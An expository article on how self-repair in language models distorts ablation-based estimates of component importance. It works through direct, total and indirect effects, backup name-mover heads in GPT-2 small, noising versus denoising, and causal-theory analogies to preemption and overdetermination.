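# Correcting ablation-based importance estimates for self-repair in language models

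## How ablation measures importance, and why self-repair distorts it

Ablation estimates how much one part of a neural network contributes to what the network does. A researcher runs the network on an input, runs it again with that part's output replaced by something uninformative, and compares the results. If the result hardly changes, the obvious interpretation is that the part did not matter much. Neuroscientists reason similarly from brain lesions. Ablation is now a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour by how its internal parts work.

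After an ablation, later parts of a large language model often change their outputs in ways that partly compensate for the removed part. Researchers call this self-repair. It causes the measured drop to understate how much the removed part contributed in the intact model, in one well-studied case by a factor of about nine.

### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Each position has its own vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the current stream and adds the result back to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and each has several attention heads running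 in parallel. MLP layers process each position separately and consist of thousands of neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

Since layers only ever add to the stream, its final value is a plain sum, a view that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the name "component" to anything that adds its output to the stream: an attention layer, a single head, an MLP layer, a single neuron. Write $c_i$ for the output of component $i$ at the position where the model makes its prediction. The final stream there is

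$$r = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

with the initial encoding counting as one of the terms. The grain is a matter of choice. An attention layer's output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, so the same $r$ splits into a few dozen large pieces or many thousands of small ones.

Two further steps turn $r$ into a prediction. First, a normalization step, either LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm, divides the stream by the normalization scale $\sigma$, which depends on the stream's size. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the stream's entries in LayerNorm and their root mean square in RMSNorm. Then the unembedding matrix converts the rescaled stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

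Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore either subtract the average logit first or use a margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a competing answer. With a margin of $m$, the correct answer is $e^m$ times as probable as the competing one.

### Three replacements

Ablating a component means putting something else in place of its output, and there are three usual choices.

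Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) objected that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on an earlier component's average output, which is in effect a constant offset, and zeroing that output removes the offset along with the information. They found the results noisy in practice.

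Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays constant, so its effect depends on the choice of set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that a head's replacement output still indicated where a name belonged but no longer carried any particular name.

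Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The replacement is a value the component really produces, but any single replacement may be unusual. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used replacements from 15 alternative prompts. On average, these removed the ablated layer's contribution, but the effect varied considerably between replacements.

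### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath and colleagues took their definitions of an effect from the theory of causal inference. Let $y$ be the logit of the answer. Let $z$ be a component's output in the intact run, the run with nothing ablated, and $z'$ its replacement. Let $m$ stand for the outputs of all later components in the intact run, and $m'$ for the outputs they produce once $z'$ has taken the place of $z$. Then:

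- total effect $= y(z', m') - y(z, m)$: ablate the component and let everything after it respond;
- direct effect $= y(z', m) - y(z, m)$: ablate the component and hold everything after it at its intact value;
- indirect effect $= y(z, m') - y(z, m)$: keep the component as it was, and give the later components the outputs they would have had after the ablation.

An ordinary ablation experiment measures the total effect. The direct effect sounds harder to get at, since it calls for holding a whole network still, but the additive structure of the stream makes it cheap. Let $w$ be the unembedding's vector for the answer token, with the fixed learned weights of the normalization step multiplied in, and let $b$ be a constant. The logit is

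$$y = \frac{(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n)\cdot w}{\sigma} + b = \frac{c_1\cdot w}{\sigma} + \frac{c_2\cdot w}{\sigma} + \dots + \frac{c_n\cdot w}{\sigma} + b$$

If $\sigma$ is held at its intact value, each term depends on only one component. The term $c_i\cdot w/\sigma$ is what component $i$ contributes directly to the logit, and is usually called its direct effect. It can be computed from a single intact run by projecting the component's output onto the answer token's direction and dividing by the scale. (For a margin, $w$ is the answer's vector minus the competitor's.) Replacing $c_i$ with $c_i'$ changes the logit by $(c_i' - c_i)\cdot w/\sigma$. With zero ablation, this change is exactly the negative of the direct effect. With resample ablation, it is nearly the same, because output from an unrelated text seldom points towards this answer. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would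 therefore lower the logit by about 0.5 if nothing else changed.

In this formula, if $\sigma$ is fixed, an ablation can change the logit only through the ablated component's own term (the direct effect) or through the terms of later components (the indirect effect). The total effect is therefore the sum of the two.

Holding the scale fixed can substantially change the estimate. The scale depends on the whole stream, so removing any component changes it, which changes every other component's contribution. If $\sigma$ shrinks by about 2 percent, a logit of 15 gains 0.3 even if no other component's output changes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the effect of fixing the scale for each attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of text. They compared the fixed-scale projection with the change in the correct token's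 logit after subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the scale. On average, the two differed by 49 percent of the size of the recomputed effect, with a wide interval of 30 to 66 percent. The difference was zero in a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm.

So the projection measures a component's contribution to the intact run exactly, but it can be far off as a prediction of what removing the component would do, even before any later head or MLP layer changes its output in response.

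A direct effect also doesn't capture the importance of components at earlier positions, however the scale is treated. Only attention moves information between positions, so these components can affect the prediction only through a later head. Their direct effect is zero by construction, however much the answer depends on them.

### A loss of 0.5 that shows up as 0.2

McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. For most layers and most prompts, the layer's direct effect exceeded its total effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a component removes what it adds to the logit and also deprives later components of an input they may need, which should do further damage.

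Rushing and Nanda give the simplest numerical case. A head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. A researcher ablates it, and its contribution falls to roughly zero. Had everything else stayed put, the logit would have fallen by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Later parts of the model must have put back the difference:

$$-0.2 = -0.5 + 0.3$$

The total effect is −0.2 and the direct effect is −0.5, and the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Ranking heads by ablation would place this head level with one that contributes 0.2 and triggers no self-repair.

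The sum doesn't show where the 0.3 came from. A later head may have added more of the answer than before. Or a later component that counteracted the head in the intact run (interpretability researchers call this erasure) may have subtracted less because it had less to counteract. A smaller normalization scale would also produce this effect. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring each component, and the right description is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent repair is the ordinary operation of a counterweight already present before any ablation.

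The figure is also a net one. If the ablation had harmed some later component, causing a loss of 0.1, and the others had restored 0.4, the measured figure would still be 0.3.

### Finding the indirect object in GPT-2 small

The standard test case is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The rule is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. The margin here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

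Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. They singled out 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. A head "attends" to a position when it gives a large weight to the information it copies from there.

| Class of head | Where it acts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the token after the first "John" | record there that the preceding token was "John" |
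| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | supply the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | the last token | pass the signal on, which lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | the last token | attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
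| Negative name mover heads | the last token | attend in the same way but push the name's logit down |
| Backup name mover heads | the last token | contribute little normally, and take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They had identified three name movers and ablated all three together to check that they had not missed any. They expected the behaviour to break down, but the margin fell by only 5 percent.

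*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured the same event using zero ablation and prompts built from a single sentence template. It recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin before and after the ablation. The table gives the averages. The row for everything else covers the MLP layers, the initial encoding and constants, and is calculated by subtraction.

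| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact run | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
| 133 other heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else | +0.261 | +0.218 | −0.043 |
| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

In the intact run, the name movers contribute 2.52 to the margin, which is nearly all of it. If ablating them left every other contribution unchanged, the margin would be about 0.06, giving Mary and John nearly even odds. The margin actually falls from 2.57 to 2.29, which lowers the odds from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The eight backup heads nearly triple their contribution, from +0.57 to +1.68.

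The backups account for only about half of the recovery. The other 133 heads restore about as much, because their combined contribution changes from opposing the correct answer to supporting it. Gong and colleagues computed the contributions after the ablation with the normalization scale of the ablated run, so some of the increase in either group could come from rescaling. But rescaling cannot explain the change of sign, since dividing by a different positive number never changes a sign. The two negative name movers, which are among the 133 heads, are a more likely source. With the name movers ablated, the stream contains less of "Mary" for them to suppress, so their negative contribution weakens. Rushing and Nanda describe earlier work that found this weakening in heads of this kind after an ablation.

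Ablation reduced the margin by 11 percent in the 2026 experiment and by 5 percent in the 2022 one. The difference probably means little, because the experiments used different prompts (Wang and colleagues used fifteen templates and had a margin of 3.56 before ablation) and different kinds of ablation. In both, removing the heads that supply the answer only slightly reduced the model's preference for it.

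Because of self-repair, ablating heads one at a time undervalues both the name movers and the backup heads that replace them. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much ablating each one alone changes the output, and none of the eight backups made the top twenty. Backup head 10.6 (layer 10, head 6, counting from zero) adds only 0.07 to the margin in the intact run, but 0.21 after the name movers are ablated.

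### Which number is the importance?

The three name movers now have two candidate importance estimates, 2.52 from direct effects and 0.28 from ablation. Direct effects leave out a head's influence on other heads, so the larger estimate isn't necessarily the true one, nor the smaller an artefact of the method. The S-inhibition heads, for example, add little to the logits themselves. When Wang and colleagues searched for heads with a large direct effect, they found only a few, all in the last layers, whereas the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. Yet removing the S-inhibition heads reduces the margin by 1.31 in the measurements by Gong and colleagues, more than four times the reduction from removing the name movers, because they steer the name movers away from "John". Direct effects therefore rank the name movers far above the S-inhibition heads, while ablation ranks them below.

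Adding the self-repair back to the measured effect does not correct the estimate. In the single-head example, the self-repair of 0.3 was defined as the direct effect minus the total effect. Adding it to the measured total effect of 0.2 therefore gives the direct effect of 0.5, which omits whatever the head contributed through later components. A correction has to distinguish changes in later components that compensate for the loss of the head from changes that are part of that loss, and the direct and total effects alone are not enough to do this.

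Self-repair also makes it unclear what importance means, a problem that both early studies of self-repair ran into. McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the parts that compensate after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda considered a component with a high direct effect that the rest of the model repairs perfectly, so that its total effect is zero. They could not say whether such a component is irrelevant, or important and compensated for. The name movers are close to a real example, because they supply almost the entire margin and yet the model does almost as well without them. It is unclear whether their direct effect or their total effect, if either, measures their importance.

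## What causal theory says a single ablation can reveal

If ablating a component leaves the output unchanged, the component may have contributed nothing, or it may have produced the whole output and had a substitute. McGrath and colleagues built a very small model that shows both possibilities. An input $u$ sets the first part of the model to $x = u$. A later part reads both $x$ and $u$ and adds $f(x,u)$, so the output is

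$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

They asked which functions $f$ would make the total effect of setting $x$ to zero come out as zero, and gave two.

In the erasure case, $f = -x$. The later part cancels whatever the first part writes, and $y$ is always 0. In the backup case, $f = 0$ as long as $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. The later part adds nothing while the first part is intact and supplies the missing value when it isn't. (McGrath and colleagues reserve the word self-repair for the backup case. In the broader sense, both cases count.)

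With $u = 2$, the numbers are:

| | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact run | $x = 2$, $f = -2$, $y = 0$ | $x = 2$, $f = 0$, $y = 2$ |
| $x$ ablated | $x = 0$, $f = 0$, $y = 0$ | $x = 0$, $f = 2$, $y = 2$ |
| Total effect of the ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect ($f$ stays at its intact value) | −2 | −2 |
| Self-repair | +2 | +2 |

The last three rows are identical, although the two models work differently. In the erasure model, $x$ made no net difference to the output of the intact run. In the backup model, $x$ supplied the entire output, and something else supplied it after the ablation. A total effect of zero correctly predicts that removing $x$ will leave the output of either model unchanged, but it correctly describes what $x$ was doing before the ablation only in the erasure model.

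To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to measure something besides the effect of ablating $x$. One option is the later part's contribution to the intact run, which is −2 under erasure and 0 under backup. Another is the effect of removing the later part alone, which raises $y$ from 0 to 2 under erasure and leaves it at 2 under backup. Real networks mix the two. In their Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues saw a later attention layer add more after an ablation while late MLP layers subtracted less.

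### Noising and denoising

An ablation damages one part of a working run, but an experiment can also do the reverse and repair one part of a damaged run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends choosing between the two carefully, because they can give very different results.

Noising and denoising both use an original input and a corrupted one. The original is the input of interest, such as the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted input is a similar text that lacks whatever produces the answer, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. For noising, a researcher runs the model on the original input, replaces one component's output with its output on the corrupted input, and measures how much of the margin disappears. This is a resample ablation with a carefully chosen replacement. For denoising, the researcher runs the model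 on the corrupted input, replaces one component's output with its output on the original input, and measures how much of the margin returns. Noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it; neither property implies the other.

The two experiments use four runs in all. Write $Y(R, M)$ for the output, where $R$ is 1 if the rest of the model runs on the original input and 0 if it runs on the corrupted one, and $M$ is 1 or 0 according to which input supplies the component's output. Everything after the component recomputes freely in all four runs. Then

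$$\text{noising effect} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$
$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. Suppose that two components, A and B, feed a third, which produces the answer if either A or B carries its original value (an OR gate). Noising A changes nothing, because B is still intact. Denoising A restores the answer completely. Now suppose that the third component needs both (an AND gate). Noising A destroys the answer, and denoising A achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted. With an output of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, the four runs for component A give:

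| Gate | $Y(1,1)$ | $Y(1,0)$ | $Y(0,1)$ | $Y(0,0)$ | Noising | Denoising | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Backup heads resemble the OR gate. Components in series, where a later head needs an earlier one's output, resemble the AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a neuron needs both words and an attention head has to fetch one of them from the previous position.

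The same four runs distinguish the two versions of the toy model, which have the same total effect and the same direct effect. Let $u$ be 2 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising $x$ has an effect of 0 in both models. Denoising it has an effect of 2 in the backup model and 0 in the erasure model.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out what separates the two measures in a transformer. Their result is that

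$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$
$$\text{interaction} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

The interaction arises because every component of a transformer has a bypass. The residual stream and the other heads in the component's layer carry information around it. Later layers process the sum of the component's output and the bypass nonlinearly, so the effect of changing the component depends on what the bypass carries at the time. The interaction term measures this dependence, and every noising experiment includes it in full.

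The effect of switching the whole input from corrupted to original splits in a similar way:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \text{denoising effect} + [\,Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\,] + \text{interaction}$$

The bracket is the effect of restoring everything except the component. The interaction is the effect that appears only when the component and everything else are both restored.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' names for these quantities conflict with McGrath and colleagues'. Vaidyanathan and colleagues study the effect of the *input* on the output, so their "indirect effect" is the part of that effect that passes through the component, including the route from the component straight to the logits. McGrath and colleagues use the term for the *component's* effect through later components, which excludes that route. A head that only writes to the logits therefore has an indirect effect of zero under McGrath and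 colleagues' definition, but possibly a very large one under Vaidyanathan and colleagues'. The noising effect is a "natural indirect effect" to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, but apart from its sign it is the total effect of a resample ablation to McGrath and colleagues. The terms also vary within causal inference, where Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect corresponds to denoising.

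How large can the interaction be? Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's original and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the same difference for the bypass. Let $\Psi$ be the model's output as a function of the residual stream at the point where the component writes to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

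Here $P$ is the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs, and $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply $\Psi$ curves. Noising and denoising compare points separated by the same step $\delta_M$, but the two steps start $\delta_B$ apart. The step has the same effect from both starting points if $\Psi$ has the same slope everywhere, but if $\Psi$ curves, the effects differ because the slope changes between them. The interaction is negative when $\Psi$ levels off as contributions accumulate, as in the OR gate, and positive when $\Psi$ steepens, as in the AND gate.

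The interaction is zero if changing the input leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected, or if the later layers respond linearly over the relevant range. It should be small when the two inputs are nearly the same.

### How far the two rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by ranking all the attention heads in a model by each measure. They used several sizes of GPT-2 and some newer models, the latest being Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 from 2024. The rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

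| Task | Corrupted input | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a date range with a later year | starting year changed to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
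| Indirect object identification | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a date range with a later year | starting year changed to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The pattern broadly fits the bound. The rankings are nearly the same when the inputs are closely matched but can be almost unrelated when the inputs are dissimilar. A result based on only one of the two measures may therefore reflect the choice of prompts as much as a property of the model.

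Making the corrupted input more similar to the original can shrink the interaction, but the most similar input is not always best, because it can also make some heads harder to detect. Swapping the names, for example, leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so noising the heads that detect the repetition changes little. All four induction heads then fall outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted input has three unrelated names.

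Artificial benchmarks mostly lack such interactions. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct explanation of the network in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs, and in 99 of them the interaction was negligible (below 0.00001) for every component and every pair of inputs. This is because the compiler stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so an operation reads only the variables it needs. An importance measure that performs well on compiled networks has therefore barely been tested on interactions.

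### What each ranking loses in GPT-2 small

The indirect object identification circuit is a better test because Wang and colleagues established the roles of its heads partly by ablating whole groups of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 prompt pairs, using three unrelated names for the corrupted input. The table gives ten of the heads, with ranks out of 144 in brackets.

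| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | backup | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | backup | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 9.7 | backup | +0.154 (9) | +0.336 (11) | +0.181 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
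| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

(It is a coincidence that the figures for head 9.9 resemble the direct and total effects that Gong and colleagues found for all three name movers together.)

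Noising badly underestimates the importance of the name movers. Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run recovers more of the margin than restoring any other head, yet corrupting it in an intact run lowers the margin by only 0.29. Corrupting head 9.6 raises the margin by 0.47, which ranks it third from the bottom, just above the two negative name movers.

Five of the eight backup heads have a negative interaction, so their estimated importance is lower under noising than under denoising. The effect on rank is clearest for the four that behave most like name movers, which rank between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising.

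Subtracting the interaction and ranking heads by denoising alone discards a different part of the circuit. The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads all rank in the top 26 by noising. By denoising, only head 5.5 stays in the top 26, at 19th, and the others fall as low as 139th. S-inhibition head 8.6 falls from 1st to 133rd. These heads act by steering the name movers. The corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so even when the signal about the repetition is restored, the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. The steering heads' contribution is therefore almost all interaction, which the subtraction removes.

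Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends accepting a component if it passes either kind of test, and the measurements in GPT-2 small give this some support. Of the 26 heads in the circuit, 23 are in the top 26 by at least one of the two measures. The three exceptions (the two negative name movers and backup head 11.2) lower the margin, and a ranking by absolute size would have caught them. But the two lists together also include 12 to 19 heads from outside the circuit. Some may be false alarms, and others may be heads that Wang and colleagues missed.

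The averages also hide how much the denoising effect varies between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, this variation is larger than the average effect. The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the heads that compensate when the name movers are removed. Head 11.2, whose interaction is near zero, switches from reducing the margin to increasing it, while head 10.10 hardly changes.

### Overdetermination and preemption

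Philosophers have debated this kind of case for decades. An ablation is a version of lawyers' but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Mueller uses a standard example to describe two situations in which the test gives the wrong answer.

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike together and either would have been enough, the shattering is overdetermined. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under the but-for test. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's. The bottle would still have broken without her throw, but most people would say that she broke it and he didn't.

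Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption. Overdetermination would be harder to detect, because a researcher who removes components one at a time would find nothing to follow up. But he acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that work in parallel usually add up, so each component still makes a measurable difference.

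Mueller expects single ablations to find the head that normally performs the task and to miss only its backup, but this requires the backup to be imperfect. Under perfect preemption, ablating either head alone changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda think that backups are usually imperfect, and that the original head therefore remains visible with a reduced effect. The evidence from the name movers is mixed. Head 9.9 keeps about a ninth of its denoising effect under noising, but head 9.6's effect has the wrong sign.

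Mueller argues that the difficulty in the bottle example also arises, in a different form, for logits. A bottle either breaks or doesn't, while a logit can fall by any amount, so one might expect a partial cause to produce a partial drop. But when two neurons drive a third into saturation, each has a small marginal effect, however much they matter together. Researchers also usually drop every component whose effect falls below a threshold, which reduces the graded measure to a yes-or-no judgment.

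This asymmetry affects how to interpret any single experiment. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), if behaviour degrades after an intervention, the component may well have a role in the mechanism, but if behaviour does not degrade, the component may still have one.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles preemption by applying the but-for test while allowing the researcher to hold other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Removing Billy's throw does not save the bottle, whichever facts we hold fixed.

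Removing $x$ while holding $f$ at its intact value is very close to measuring a direct effect. In the backup model, where that intact value is 0, the output falls from 2 to 0, which correctly identifies $x$ as the source. Some of the proposed corrections freeze later components for the same reason.

The test handles erasure poorly. One of Halpern's examples has the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives, and would also have survived if neither had done anything. But if the poison is held fixed and the antidote removed, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival. Halpern agrees that this is unreasonable. In the erasure model, holding $f$ at −2 and removing $x$ moves the output from 0 to −2, so the definition counts $x$ as a cause of the output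 even though it had no net effect on it.

His remedy is to exclude situations that are too abnormal, such as one where the assassin poisons the coffee even though the antidote that prompted him is absent. It isn't obvious how to apply this to a network. A later layer that subtracts 2 when there is nothing to cancel is certainly abnormal, but so is a backup head that stays inactive when the name movers are removed, and the correct verdict on backup requires allowing the second case.

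### Whether a component has one true importance

If each component had a single true importance score, the scores for A and B would have to add up to the total effect of switching the whole input from corrupted to original. In both gates, this switch raises the output by 1. For the OR gate, noising gives A and B scores of 0 each, which add up to 0, and denoising gives them 1 each, which add up to 2. For the AND gate, noising gives a total of 2 and denoising a total of 0. Neither method gives 1 because the interaction belongs to A and B jointly, and noising counts all of it towards each of them while denoising counts none. Splitting the interaction equally would make the scores add up to 1, but nothing in the network shows that an equal split is correct.

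When the interaction is zero, noising and denoising give the same number for that component and that pair of inputs. Otherwise the number depends on a convention. Halpern takes a similar view of causality in general. He knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

His verdicts also depend on which variables the description includes. Suppose that lightning and a dropped match each suffice to start a forest fire, and both occur. Under his modified definition, the two together are a cause, but neither is a cause by itself. If the description adds variables that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a cause by itself. Splitting an attention layer into heads, or an MLP layer into neurons, also adds variables, so whether a component counts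 as a cause could depend on the level of detail at which the network is described.

Importance could instead be a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose that someone who votes for the winner of an election bears less responsibility if the result is 11–0 than if it is 6–5. By that standard, a name mover head with several capable backups matters less than one with none, even if both write the same amount to the logits. Ablating each head gives roughly the same ranking, which suggests that the small effect measured for the head with backups is a reasonable measure of its responsibility, though it doesn't show which head produced the output.

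An importance score may have no single correct explanation to match. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues on networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be enumerated. Several different circuits generally reproduced the same behaviour, and a component could be essential to one circuit but absent from another.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that measuring the interaction is more useful than trying to remove it. A large negative value means that noising may undervalue a head that can perform much of the task alone. A large positive value indicates that the head's contribution depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these values in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do, but few other models and tasks have a comparable account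 to check against.

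## Comparing direct and total effects of the same ablation

Comparing the direct and total effects of a single ablation doesn't require knowing the circuit in advance, and it works on ordinary text. One intact run and one ablated run are enough to compute both effects, and the difference between the two effects is the self-repair.

The gap alone doesn't distinguish backup from erasure, since it was +2 in both cases in the toy model. But the ablated run also gives the output of every later component. Comparing those outputs with the ones from the intact run shows which components produced the gap, and whether they added more of the answer or subtracted less.

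### Chinchilla, layer by layer

McGrath and colleagues applied this design to all 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers of their Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, each with a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

For each prompt, they computed every layer's direct effect at the last position. Then they replaced one layer's output at that position with its output on another prompt, let the rest of the model run, and recomputed every direct effect. They averaged the results over 15 replacement prompts.

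This gives two profiles of each layer's direct effect, one for the intact run and one for the ablated run. The profiles must match before the ablated layer, because earlier layers don't depend on it. At the ablated layer, the direct effect drops to about zero. Any difference in later layers is a response to the ablation.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers had smaller direct effects than in the intact run, including layers that had been suppressing the answer. The response to the ablation therefore combined backup from a single attention layer with weaker erasure by MLP layers.

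An unchanged direct effect doesn't prove that a layer was unaffected. Layer 20 might have restored both the answer and features that the other layers needed as input. McGrath and colleagues raised this possibility and noted that ruling it out would require ablating several layers together.

### The compensatory effect

To summarize the response in one number, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all the later layers. Let $\text{DE}_l$ be the direct effect of layer $l$ in the intact run, and $\text{DE}'_l$ its direct effect in the run with layer $k$ ablated. The compensatory effect of ablating $k$ is

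$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l \text{ after } k} (\text{DE}'_l - \text{DE}_l)$$

where the sum covers attention and MLP layers alike. Suppose that the ablated layer had a direct effect of 1.0. After the ablation, a later attention layer's direct effect rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and a later MLP layer's rises from −0.5 to −0.2. The compensatory effect is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

With a fixed normalization scale, the compensatory effect equals the indirect effect, which is the difference between the total and direct effects. If the scale changes, this difference also includes the rescaling of the outputs of all earlier layers, which the compensatory effect omits because it sums only over later layers.

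For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect across all prompts and fitted a straight line. The slope estimates how much of each lost logit the later layers restore. The share of variance explained indicates how predictable that response is.

In the middle of the network, the two effects were closely related, with the best fit at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past the 13th, so the repair was incomplete. McGrath and colleagues estimated that later layers restored about 70 percent of the loss in the middle layers, where the response was strongest. An ablation there would therefore measure less than a third of the layer's direct effect.

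The 92 percent is the share of variance the line explains, not the repair rate. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of every loss, the line would explain 100 percent of the variance, but its slope would be 0.1.

The relationship broke down at both ends of the network. The last layers have few layers after them to respond, so their direct effect is nearly all they have. Early attention layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, so almost all of their total effect must come through changes in later layers. Where the logit falls, those changes are damage, so "compensatory effect" is a misleading name for their sum when an early layer is ablated.

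After ablations in early layers, most of the change was in the attention layers. By layer 22, the MLP response tracked the direct effect more closely than the attention response did, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92 percent to the "Hydra effect", their name for one attention layer taking over from another, but this breakdown suggests that the most predictable response in the model was mostly reduced erasure.

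As in the toy model, the total effect understates a layer's net contribution under backup but not under erasure. Adding back the whole 70 percent would therefore give the wrong net contribution for layer 23.

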